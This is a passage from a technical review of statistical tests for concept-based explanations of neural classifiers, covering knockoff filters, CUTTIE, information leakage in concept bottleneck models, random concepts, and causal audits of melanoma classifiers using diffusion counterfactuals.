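Suppose all residuals have variance 1, and both regressions miss the same pattern, each with a mean squared error of 0.01. With 10,000 images, the product of the two mean squared errors equals 1/n, and T is shifted by √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. A nominal 5 percent test then rejects a null concept in 17 percent of samples. With 40,000 images and the same errors, it rejects in 52 percent. More images help only if the regressions become more accurate as well. The test also misses any dependence that leaves the residuals uncorrelated on average.

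*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) applies this test inside a network that predicts the activity of DNA sequences. Its method, CUTTIE, tests the individual units of a layer instead of concepts named in advance. Units are often so strongly correlated that none adds much information beyond the others. CUTTIE therefore uses separate data to group them into a tree of clusters, then tests whether a cluster carries information about the outcome beyond the rest of the layer. It starts with the whole layer and tests a cluster's parts only after rejecting that cluster's null hypothesis.

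A cluster's p-value must be at most α times the cluster's share of the units. In a layer of 32 units with α = 0.05, the p-value must be at most 0.0125 for a cluster of eight and about 0.0016 for a single unit. This limits the family-wise error rate over the whole tree if the individual p-values are valid.

In simulations, the error rate stayed close to 5 percent. When two units detected motifs (short DNA patterns) with a correlation of 0.9, CUTTIE could attribute the information to the pair even in samples too small to test either unit alone. In a network trained on DNA from zebrafish embryos, CUTTIE selected 112 of 352 units, and many of their patterns matched known binding sites of regulatory proteins. The error rate applies only to the selection of units, not to the matching with binding sites.

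CUTTIE uses the measured activity as its outcome, so it does not test the network's own predictions. The network can still affect the test through the scores CUTTIE gives the units. These can be activations, which show what a unit detects, or relevance scores, which show how much it contributes to the output. A unit that the network ignores has a relevance of zero and drops out before the test.

### When the list omits what the classifier uses

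Even with perfect knowledge of the concepts' distribution, testing Ŷ does not establish that the classifier uses a selected concept, because the test conditions only on the concepts in the list. If the classifier relies on something outside the list, any listed concept that correlates with it can be a correct discovery even if the classifier does not use it.

The test can find strong evidence for a concept the classifier doesn't use, as in the earlier example of goatees and jaw shape. Suppose the score for "male" equals jaw shape, which is not on the list of concepts, while "goatee" is on the list and has a correlation of 0.3 with jaw shape. If the other listed concepts are unrelated to both, the test is right to reject the null hypothesis for "goatee". With 10,000 images, a residual-based statistic would be around 0.3 × √10,000 = 30. Even a correlation of 0.05 would give a statistic of around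 5, which is a clear rejection.

If five listed concepts each add some information about jaw shape, a powerful test selects all five. The false discovery rate is then zero, even though the classifier uses none of them.

Adding jaw shape to the list solves the problem only if the extractor measures it exactly. Once A is known, the score is known and B has nothing to add. But suppose the measured jaw shape has a correlation of 0.9 with the real one, and the measurement error is random. The partial correlation between B and the score, given the measured jaw shape, is

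$$\frac{0.3 - 0.9 \times 0.27}{\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2}\,\sqrt{1 - 0.27^2}} \approx 0.14$$

where 0.27 is the correlation between B and the measured jaw shape. With 10,000 images, the statistic would still be about 14.

The digit experiment probably contains a case of this kind. The test found green fives important for the predicted number of red threes, but the list of concepts did not include red threes. Someone who knew only the numbers of orange threes and green fives could guess the number of red threes correctly in 90 percent of images. The network was right in more than 99 percent, so it must have looked at the red threes. Teneggi and Sulam also applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the pixels behind a prediction, and it marked only the red threes. This may be an accurate picture of what the network used, though they regard it as a failure to show the role of green fives.

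One of the CUTTIE simulations shows the effect of a missing variable. The network used eight shortcut units, whose motifs did not affect the outcome. Four of these were each paired, at a correlation of 0.5, with a unit that the network ignored even though its motif did affect the outcome. When the test used activations, it included all the units, so the shortcuts were null and the error rate stayed near 5 percent. When it used relevance scores, the ignored units dropped out, and the four shortcuts paired with them carried information that no remaining unit supplied. With 2,000 or more sequences, CUTTIE selected these four, which was correct by its own definition.

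Omissions of this kind are hard to avoid for classifiers like those Teneggi and Sulam tested, because about 20 concepts can't describe everything in an embedding of several hundred dimensions. An analyst can check how well the listed concepts together predict the score. A poor fit shows that a concept may be missing, but one may also be missing when the fit is good, since several proxies for jaw shape could together predict the score well.

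Conditioning on the whole embedding would leave nothing out, but it would make the test useless because each concept value is computed from the embedding, so every concept would be null. CUTTIE avoids this by testing some units of a layer given the others. When it uses activations, its test covers nearly everything the layer passes on, but the analyst has to work out afterwards what the selected units represent.

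## Does a certified concept mean what its name says?

The knockoff filter does not use the concepts' names in its calculation. If someone swapped the names "beard" and "earrings", the filter would select the same columns with the same W, but under the wrong names. Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues covers any extractor, including one whose values are unrelated to the names of its concepts.

Post-hoc CBMs are especially prone to this problem because their builders usually have no concept labels for the images they want to classify. Each concept value is a projection, or weighted sum, of the fixed network's activations, and the weights have to come from other images or another model.

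### Random projections can classify well

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, built post-hoc CBMs from meaningless concepts for CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They drew the weights of each projection at random, kept them fixed, and trained only a linear head. As they added random projections, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with real concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random ones.

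The reason is that enough random projections preserve the information in the activations. Suppose the d activations of a layer vary in only m independent directions, so that a = Uz, where z has m entries and U is a fixed matrix. The K random concepts are c = Pa. If K is at least m, a head can recover the activations exactly:

$$a = U\,(PU)^{+}\,c$$

where the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. The head can then apply the original classifier to a.

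For example, let a layer have activations (u, v, u + v), so d = 3 and m = 2. Random weights (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 1, 2) give the concepts c₁ = 2u − v and c₂ = u + 3v. If the original class score was u, a head with weights 3/7 and 1/7 reproduces it, since (3c₁ + c₂)/7 = u.

Real activations may lie near a curved surface instead. Random projections still roughly preserve distances on such a surface, and the number of projections needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only with the logarithm of d. A sufficiently flexible head could then recover the original decision, although training may not find such a head.

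An earlier experiment shows how quickly accuracy can rise. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 using random planes through the space of pixel values. The side of each plane on which an image fell served as a meaningless concept. One network learned to predict these concepts, and a second used its outputs to predict whether the digit was even.

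| Random concepts | Accuracy with true yes-or-no values | Accuracy with the network's confidence values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that used the pixels directly reached 99 percent.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can classify images accurately even when its concept names are meaningless. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept names given to a vision-language model with random strings or terms from Roman law. Linear CBMs still classified more than 85 percent of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. A linear extractor followed by a linear head is equivalent to a single linear classifier, so the choice of concepts hardly affects accuracy. With a nonlinear extractor, random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

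### Why the filter would select them

None of these studies used knockoffs, so we can only infer how their findings apply to the filter. In the example with activations (u, v, u + v), suppose the label depends on u. The best linear prediction uses both c₁ and c₂, so neither concept is null under Theorem 2. If someone names them "beard" and "necktie", a powerful filter will select both, and statistically neither selection is a false positive.

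The same applies to longer lists. If 39 concepts are random projections of activations that vary in several hundred directions and carry some linear information about the label, then with probability 1 all 39 coefficients in β_φ are non-zero. The filter could therefore certify all 39 names with a false discovery rate of zero. This no longer holds when there are more projections than directions, because each column is then an exact weighted sum of the others, a case Theorem 2 excludes.

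### Concept images that differ from the task images

Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two reasons a learned concept may not match its name. The first is that the images used to learn the concept can differ from the images the classifier works on. Someone might learn a direction for "striped" from fabrics in Broden, a general collection of annotated images, and then apply it to images of birds. The word means the same in both, but the activations can differ so much that the direction no longer detects stripes.

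They adapt a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

$$\text{error on task images} \;\le\; \text{error on concept images} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d + \text{two further terms}$$

Of the two remaining terms, one reflects the limited number of images, and the other is the error of the best single projection for both datasets together. To estimate the distance d̂, an analyst trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart by their activations. The estimate is d̂ = 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. If the classifier does no better than chance, ε is 0.5 and the distance is zero. If it errs on 10 percent of images, half the distance is 0.8, and the bound is not very informative because the error it limits can't exceed 1.

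The distance is more useful for comparing possible concept datasets, and requires no concept labels for the task images. On Elements, it correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of accuracy between datasets. For CUB and Broden the correlation was above 0.85, although two datasets allow only four pairings.

### Systematic errors in generated labels

The second source is labels from a vision-language model. The model can label the task images themselves, which avoids the shift, but its errors may be systematic. If it reports a boat wherever it detects water, the projection for "boat" learns to respond to water.

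Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a linear projection trained on generated labels c̃ is also optimal for the true labels c* if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x))\, f_j(x)\right] = 0$$

for every activation f_j. The labels need not be correct, provided that their errors are unrelated to the activations. The two proposed measures are therefore the average size of the errors and their correlation with the activations.

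The Elements experiments compare both sources of error. The trained head learns from the projections, while the ideal head applies the correct rule for mapping true concepts to the 36 classes, so the ideal head works only if each projection measures the concept it is named after.

| Training of the projections | Concept accuracy on task images | Class accuracy, trained head | Class accuracy, ideal head |
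|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visually different images, correct labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained head's results don't reveal any of the failures. Concept accuracy can also mislead, because it includes correct reports that a concept is absent. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches images for objects described in words, scored 85 percent even though it often failed to find the concepts in these drawings. The ideal head performed barely above chance.

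Random label noise does little damage, though not quite for the stated reason (this is an original calculation, not a published result). Flipping a label always moves it away from the true value, so the error correlates with the concept and usually with some activations. But with 25 percent of labels flipped, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent, so a cut-off of 0.5 still separates the two.

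The correlation measure averaged 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, where lower is better. The ideal head instead ranks DINOv3 best and Grounding DINO worst, so such small differences are a poor basis for choosing a labelling model. On CUB, all three models' errors also correlated significantly with the activations.

A labelling procedure can reveal the class directly. VLG-CBM, which uses Grounding DINO, searches each training image only for concepts assigned to that image's class. If it searches for a concept only in photographs of zebras, any detection identifies a zebra, even if the concept's name is nonsense. When *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced all of VLG-CBM's concept names with meaningless text, the model could still predict classes correctly from one or two concepts.

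### Information leakage

Even human concept labels don't guarantee that a column contains only the named concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models that each used a single concept to predict arthritis grade. When they trained the extractor and head together, the error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. A model given the true value of the same concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80. The extractor must have put additional information about arthritis into the concept value, a problem called leakage.

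Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even when the extractor learned without the class labels. They trained it to recognise fours and fives on images that contained neither, so both concepts were always absent. A second network still predicted whether a digit was odd or even from the extractor's two confidence values, with 69 percent accuracy compared with 50 percent by chance. The confidence values depend on how much an image resembles a four or a five, and that resemblance carries information about other digits.

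They warn against treating a learned concept's usefulness as evidence that the human concept correlates with the label. This warning applies to the filter. Suppose the column "young" equals annotated youth plus 0.1 times jaw shape, with both scaled to variance 1. Youth is unrelated to the label and to the other listed concepts. Jaw shape is not on the list, and it has a correlation of 0.5 with the label and none with youth or the listed concepts. The column then has a correlation of 0.995 with the annotations, but its coefficient for the label is about 0.05, five times the random error with 10,000 images. The filter could therefore easily select "young" because of jaw shape. Splitting the data doesn't prevent this, since the leaked information is also present in new photographs.

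CSR-CBM trains its extractor partly on class error, which encourages leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example close to CelebA, in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help predict "male".

Researchers now disagree about whether leakage is always harmful. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines task leakage by the condition

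$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells about another, Ĉ_i is the learned concept value and C_i the true one. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model without leakage then loses accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore considers some leakage benign if the model still responds correctly when people supply true concept values. That is a reasonable defence of such a model as a classifier. It doesn't rescue a certificate for "young" that depends on jaw shape.

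Low measured leakage doesn't show that a concept means what its name says either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four architectures and found average task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) and 0.002 for a variant called ECBM. ECBM scored low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Latents named after training

People name a VAE's latent variables only after training, by looking at how each one changes the decoded images, as Xu and colleagues did with Colored MNIST. A name such as "width" may therefore leave out the effect that led the filter to select that variable.

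A latent's number has no fixed meaning either. The standard Gaussian distribution is the same for every latent and symmetric around zero, so swapping latents 3 and 7 throughout the encoder and decoder, or reversing a latent's sign, changes neither the reconstructions nor the training penalty. Two training runs can therefore encode width in different latents, or divide it differently among several. This problem is separate from the instability of CAVs under different random images.

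Mahinpei and colleagues observed something similar in a CBM with one unlabelled value, which they hoped would capture a missing concept. They measured how well this value ranked images with the concept above images without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average across training runs was 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the value's relation to the concept changed greatly from run to run.

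If an analyst retrains a VAE ten times and latent 7 is selected in eight runs, that is not evidence for any one property. To get such evidence, the analyst has to either match the latents between runs or keep one extractor fixed and repeat only the knockoff draws.

Automatic naming has similar problems. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) finds directions in CLIP's activations and names them from a list of 20,000 common English words. It reports that the images scoring highest on a direction match its name well across four datasets. A reproducibility study, *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman et al., 2025), found that many active directions did not match their names. Byrman et al. improved the matching, but this slightly reduced accuracy.

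### Checking the names

The most direct check is to compare the concept values with human labels on task images that the extractor has not seen, and class accuracy is not a substitute for this. An analyst can also check for leakage by testing whether the value of "young" still predicts gender among photographs annotated as young. A positive result would not prove leakage, because people within this group also differ in how young they look.

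*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* proposes a score for the whole list of concepts. The method orders the concepts by their true correlation with the label, from weakest to strongest, and measures how much better the learned values predict the label than the true values do.

When task labels are scarce, the distance between concept images and task images can at least indicate a shift. The measure for systematic label errors needs true labels, so it suits a small annotated sample. Tapli and colleagues propose another measure that needs no labels. For each image, it computes an entropy that is lower, and therefore better, when a few concepts have much higher similarity scores than the rest. On ImageNet100 the average was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for terms from Roman law, but on CUB the averages were much closer, at 4.31 and 4.49. This measure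 assesses how well a list of concepts suits the images, but it doesn't test whether each column measures its concept.

Random concepts are a useful baseline for all such measures. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test whether an explanation's score for faithfulness to the classifier gets worse as they randomise its concepts. One earlier measure trains a small network to reconstruct the activations from the concepts. In one version, its predictions agreed with the classifier's for 9 percent of images when the explanation was perfect and 98 percent when it was fully random. Their own measure, which adds up the concept values weighted by importance, passed the test.

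One could easily add the same baseline to the knockoff procedure by replacing the 39 concepts with 39 random projections, making new knockoffs and running the filter again. If the filter selects about as many columns as before, the length of the original list is no evidence that its names are right. A much shorter list would be encouraging, but each original name would still need checking against labelled images.

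## Does the classifier respond when a certified concept is changed?

A classifier may ignore a concept even if the concept is on the certified list and its column measures the named concept. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give the example of street photographs in which cars and bicycles occur together with a correlation of 0.8. A classifier that recognises bicycles without relying on cars still gives higher bicycle scores to photographs with cars, because most of them also contain bicycles. Erasing the cars would leave the scores almost unchanged.

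A test of association compares photographs as they occur, and more photographs only make the association more certain. Testing whether cars affect the classifier's output requires adding or removing a car without changing the rest of the picture.

Koh and colleagues overwrote a concept value inside the model, which leaves the image unchanged. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) build a wrapper around a trained network that computes its output from concept vectors, and measure the effects of replacing one vector. They state that these effects hold within the wrapper, and they make no claims about changes to the input.

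### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

where f(I) is the score for an image I, and do(C=1) means that someone makes the concept present and leaves all the other concepts as they are. The definition assumes that this is possible, which it isn't if two concepts exclude each other.

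They first measured the effect on artificial images of a single bar, whose colour they could change exactly. The class was the bar's orientation and the concept was its colour, red or green.

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect of colour | Estimate from a generative model | Difference in average scores | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
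| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the top row, the network ignored colour. If the two classes are equally large, 60 percent of the red bars and 40 percent of the green bars are horizontal, so even a perfect classifier of orientation would score red bars 0.2 higher on average. This accounts for nearly all of the 0.21 difference.

Nobody can change a concept exactly in an ordinary photograph, so Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional VAE whose decoder takes a latent code, a class label and a concept label. They decode the same code twice, with the concept label set to 1 and then to 0, to get two images that should differ only in the concept. The difference between the classifier's scores for the two images, averaged over pairs, estimates the concept's effect on the classifier's score.

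They applied this to gender classifiers trained on different subsets of CelebA. The estimated effect of blond hair was 0.06 when 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men in the training images were blond, and 0.59 when 99 percent of the women and 1 percent of the men were. Estimates made with StarGAN, another image generator, were similar, at 0.05 and 0.52. Blond hair helps to predict gender in both subsets, so the knockoff filter could certify it in both, even though the classifier trained on the first subset hardly responds to it.

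A generator can have the same problem as the explanations it is meant to check, for example by adding cars whenever it adds bicycles. Goyal and colleagues proposed two checks for this, which they tried on coloured digits. Changing the class should have a large effect, and the measured effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. Changing a randomly assigned dummy label should have no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. Failing either check suggests that an estimate is substantially wrong, though passing both does not prove that it is right.

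### Edits that change more than one concept

Newer generators make more realistic images but still tend to change correlated properties together. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) show that moving an image straight across the decision boundary of a CelebA classifier of blond hair can change hair colour, makeup and apparent gender at once. They instead move one component of the image's representation at a time. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) let users switch concepts on and off but design the edits to preserve correlations between features. Preserving correlations may make the images more realistic, but it also makes a change in the score harder to attribute to one concept.

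Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Target Scores*, measured the problem in chest X-rays. A diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step, edited the X-rays to show more pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). A separate classifier scored 14 other findings between 0 and 1, and the median finding's score drifted by 0.46. Scores tended to drift more for findings that usually accompany effusion. Penalising these side effects reduced the drift to 0.20 and hardly weakened the intended change.

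For concepts with a definite location, an analyst can check whether an edit changed the right pixels. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a procedure that marks the region an edit should affect, then requires enough change inside it and little outside. This would suit eyeglasses better than youth, which affects the whole face.

A generator trained to make its edits differ strongly can also create the contrast it is supposed to measure, as D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) warn in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*. They train theirs only to reconstruct its input, and compare each targeted deletion with a random deletion of the same size. In all six detectors they audited, removing the outcomes of events changed the score far more than removing the same number of random items, although both disturbed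 the input about equally.

### A diffusion model for skin lesions

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested a whole audit on classifiers whose training targets they knew. Their diffusion model takes seven numbers as input, one for each concept on a checklist that dermatologists use: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures (areas where part of a lesion has faded). A concept bottleneck model supplied these numbers for the training images, which came from ISIC 2020, a public collection of 33,126 photographs of skin lesions.

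To test a concept, Rahman and colleagues raise its number from 0 to 1, keep the other six and the starting noise fixed, and record the change in the classifier's melanoma logit, the logarithm of the odds it gives to melanoma. They do this from four sets of starting values. Two come from real benign lesions and melanomas, with 64 repetitions per concept, and the other two are extreme prototypes.

The generator needed a correction before any audit because about 80 percent of the prototype images had colours outside the normal range of real photographs. The average of the random starting noise largely determined each image's colour, and adjusting that average reduced the share of images outside the normal range to between 7 and 13 percent.

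A second concept model, trained separately on expert labels, then scored the edits. For four of the seven concepts (pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures), the concept's own setting raised its score more than any other setting did.

### Controls with a known target

A positive control is a classifier trained to detect one particular concept, so a sound audit should identify that concept. Rahman and colleagues began with one control for pigmentation and one for blue-whitish veil, each trained to separate the top quarter of images from the bottom quarter. They decided in advance that the target concept had to show the largest positive and significant effect from at least three of the four starting sets. Pigmentation did so from all four sets, but veil did so from none, so the audit failed the test.

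The control was at least partly at fault. Veil is so rare that only 41 of the 33,126 images had a veil score of 0.5 or more. The top and bottom quarters differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures. The classifier therefore learned mostly features other than veil, and the audit reported large effects for vascular structures and pigmentation.

Rahman and colleagues then paired each training image that scored high on the target concept with a low-scoring one that had the same melanoma label and similar scores on the other six concepts. The two groups differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target concept and by at most 0.16 in any other concept. They trained four such controls for each of the four concepts and ran several methods on them.

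| Method | What counted as a pass | Matched controls passed |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion audit | target has the largest positive and significant effect from 3 of 4 starting sets | 16 of 16 |
| TCAV, the researchers' version | target has the highest score, significantly different from random, in 6 of 8 settings | 11 of 16 |
| TCAV, from the Captum software library | the same in 3 of 4 settings | 0 of 3 |
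| Linear regression on concept scores | target has the largest coefficient | 16 of 16 |

The standards differ, so the counts are only roughly comparable. Part of TCAV's weakness comes from the layers tested. In the convolutional networks, only averaging and a linear head follow the last tested layer, so its gradient is the same for every image and each TCAV score there is exactly 0 or 1. TCAV also passed the flawed veil control, because its example images and the control's labels came from the same scores and had the same confusion with other concepts.

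The matched controls had a similar weakness. The same concept model supplied their labels and the generator's inputs, so an error in that model could make an edit and a control agree. Rahman and colleagues repeated the test with labels from the second concept model, and the audit identified the target in 12 of 12 controls for three concepts. Regression structures had only 37 training pairs, too few for a test. Both concept models learned from the same expert-labelled images, so their errors may still overlap.

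The counts also overstate how much independent evidence there is. The four controls for each concept share their training pairs and differ only in random seed or network design, so the results validate three or four concepts rather than 28 separate cases.

### Why linear regression passed too

Linear regression on concept scores identified all 16 targets without any intervention, which was easy because the images were matched. When high and low images differ only in pigmentation among the seven concepts, the output of a classifier that separates them must vary with pigmentation, so pigmentation gets the largest coefficient.

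Melanoma classifiers learn from unmatched images, where concepts occur together. Regression can then credit a concept the classifier does not use, because the concept correlates with something the classifier does use, as in the earlier example of goatees and jaw shape. Matched controls can't expose this error, because matching weakens the correlations that cause it.

The two methods disagreed on the first six melanoma classifiers audited. Linear regression gave vascular structures the largest coefficient in every classifier and regression structures a negative coefficient. In the audit, vascular structures raised the melanoma logit by only 0.29 on average, and regression structures raised it by 2.17.

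Side effects of the edits explain part of the difference. Raising vascular structures also lowered other concepts, such as pigment network. In a later analysis, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the vascular change itself added 0.40 to 1.25 logits, while the decreases in other concepts subtracted 0.12 to 0.77. The disagreement about regression structures remains unexplained.

### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

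As a negative control, Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier on images with shuffled melanoma labels to see what the audit reports when there is nothing to find. The classifier's largest response was 2 percent of the typical value for the melanoma classifiers, well below their limit of 25 percent. But all its outputs varied very little. When they divided each classifier's responses by the standard deviation of its logits on real images, the figure rose to 47 percent.

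They therefore trained 17 more null classifiers, for a total of 18. Of all combinations of null classifier, concept and starting set, 13 percent gave a positive and statistically significant response. Under the rule for positive controls, 4 of the 18 classifiers would have counted as detecting pigmentation and one as detecting a pigment network.

These results could occur even if the significance test is working correctly. A network trained on shuffled labels still computes some function of the image, and a large change in pigmentation can change its output. The test checks whether one fixed network responds on average over the generated images. If the response is 0.1 logits with a standard deviation of 0.3, then 64 repetitions give a standard error of 0.0375, and the result is significant. This is not evidence that the network learned to detect melanoma, and more images would only make the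 result more significant.

The size of the effect was more informative. Rahman and colleagues computed a standardised margin:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{\text{effect of the target} - \text{largest effect of any other concept}}{\text{standard deviation of the classifier's logits}}$$

A control with a target effect of 6, a next-largest effect of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 has a margin of 1.5. For pigment network and vascular structures, all eight controls had larger margins than every null classifier, as did seven of the eight for pigmentation. The controls for regression structures had margins between −0.06 and 0.04, so their passes under the earlier rule are weak evidence. The researchers devised the margin after seeing the results, and it still needs to be tested on new classifiers.

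A significant result is therefore hard to interpret without the effect size and the results of the same test on classifiers for which the correct answer is known. The knockoff filter has a different built-in comparison. *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (2025) describes knockoffs as negative controls. Knockoffs show how important an irrelevant concept can look for a given outcome, but not how a classifier that learned nothing relevant would behave.

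### What moved the melanoma score

Raising pigmentation increased the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, by 3.12 on average. This multiplies the odds by about 23, which would raise a predicted probability of melanoma from 5 to 54 percent. Pigmentation had the largest effect of the four usable concepts in 12 of the 15 classifiers. It also raised the logit in all six classifiers trained on HAM10000, by 4.01 on average. Regression structures had a clear effect in only one of those six.

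The pigmentation effect averaged 1.01 standard deviations in the first six ISIC classifiers and 0.23 in the null classifiers, measured using each classifier's own standard deviation. The 1.01 average exceeded the 95th percentile of the null values, 0.88. That percentile is imprecise because there were only 18 null classifiers, which also means the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 0.053.

Whether pigmentation itself caused the response is less certain. Attempts to raise it increased the veil score by 7.2 standard deviations and the pigmentation score by only 3.2. In 31 repetitions selected because pigmentation rose more than any other concept, the logit still increased by about 2 in both realistic starting sets. Veil is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. However, darker colours also raise the logit, and the measured changes in concepts and colour explained only 10 to 29 percent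 of the variance in the responses.

The generated images are also only 128 by 128 pixels, and the classifiers distinguished melanomas from benign lesions much less well in them than in real photographs, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 to 0.68 compared with 0.87 to 0.91. A classifier might respond to a generator artefact that no real lesion has. No dermatologist checked whether the edits showed the intended structures.

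### Knockoffs and the same controls

No published study appears to have tested knockoff selection with positive controls and null classifiers of this kind. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Rane and colleagues, who compared ICON with seven other methods in their simulation, tested knockoff selection. Xu and colleagues used artificial labels as the known answers in their experiment, and their change-rate check on digits measured the response of a separate classifier.

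Such a test would have to run the filter on the classifier's predictions, because the recorded labels are the same for a melanoma classifier and for one trained on shuffled labels.

The minimum of 1/q selections would remain an obstacle. With seven concepts, it rules out any selection at a target rate of 10 percent. At 20 percent, any selection must include at least five concepts, so at least four would be wrong for a control with one target. A fair test would need controls with ten or more targets, such as classifiers trained on labels computed from ten CelebA attributes. The betting tests of Teneggi and Sulam can select a single concept, so the existing melanoma controls could be used with them.

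A null classifier, such as a network trained on shuffled labels, would be just as useful here. Its output still depends on the image, so the filter might select many concepts, and each could be a correct discovery about that network's predictions. To distinguish these concepts from a list for a properly trained classifier, an analyst would have to put both classifiers' outputs on the same scale and compare the sizes of the W statistics.
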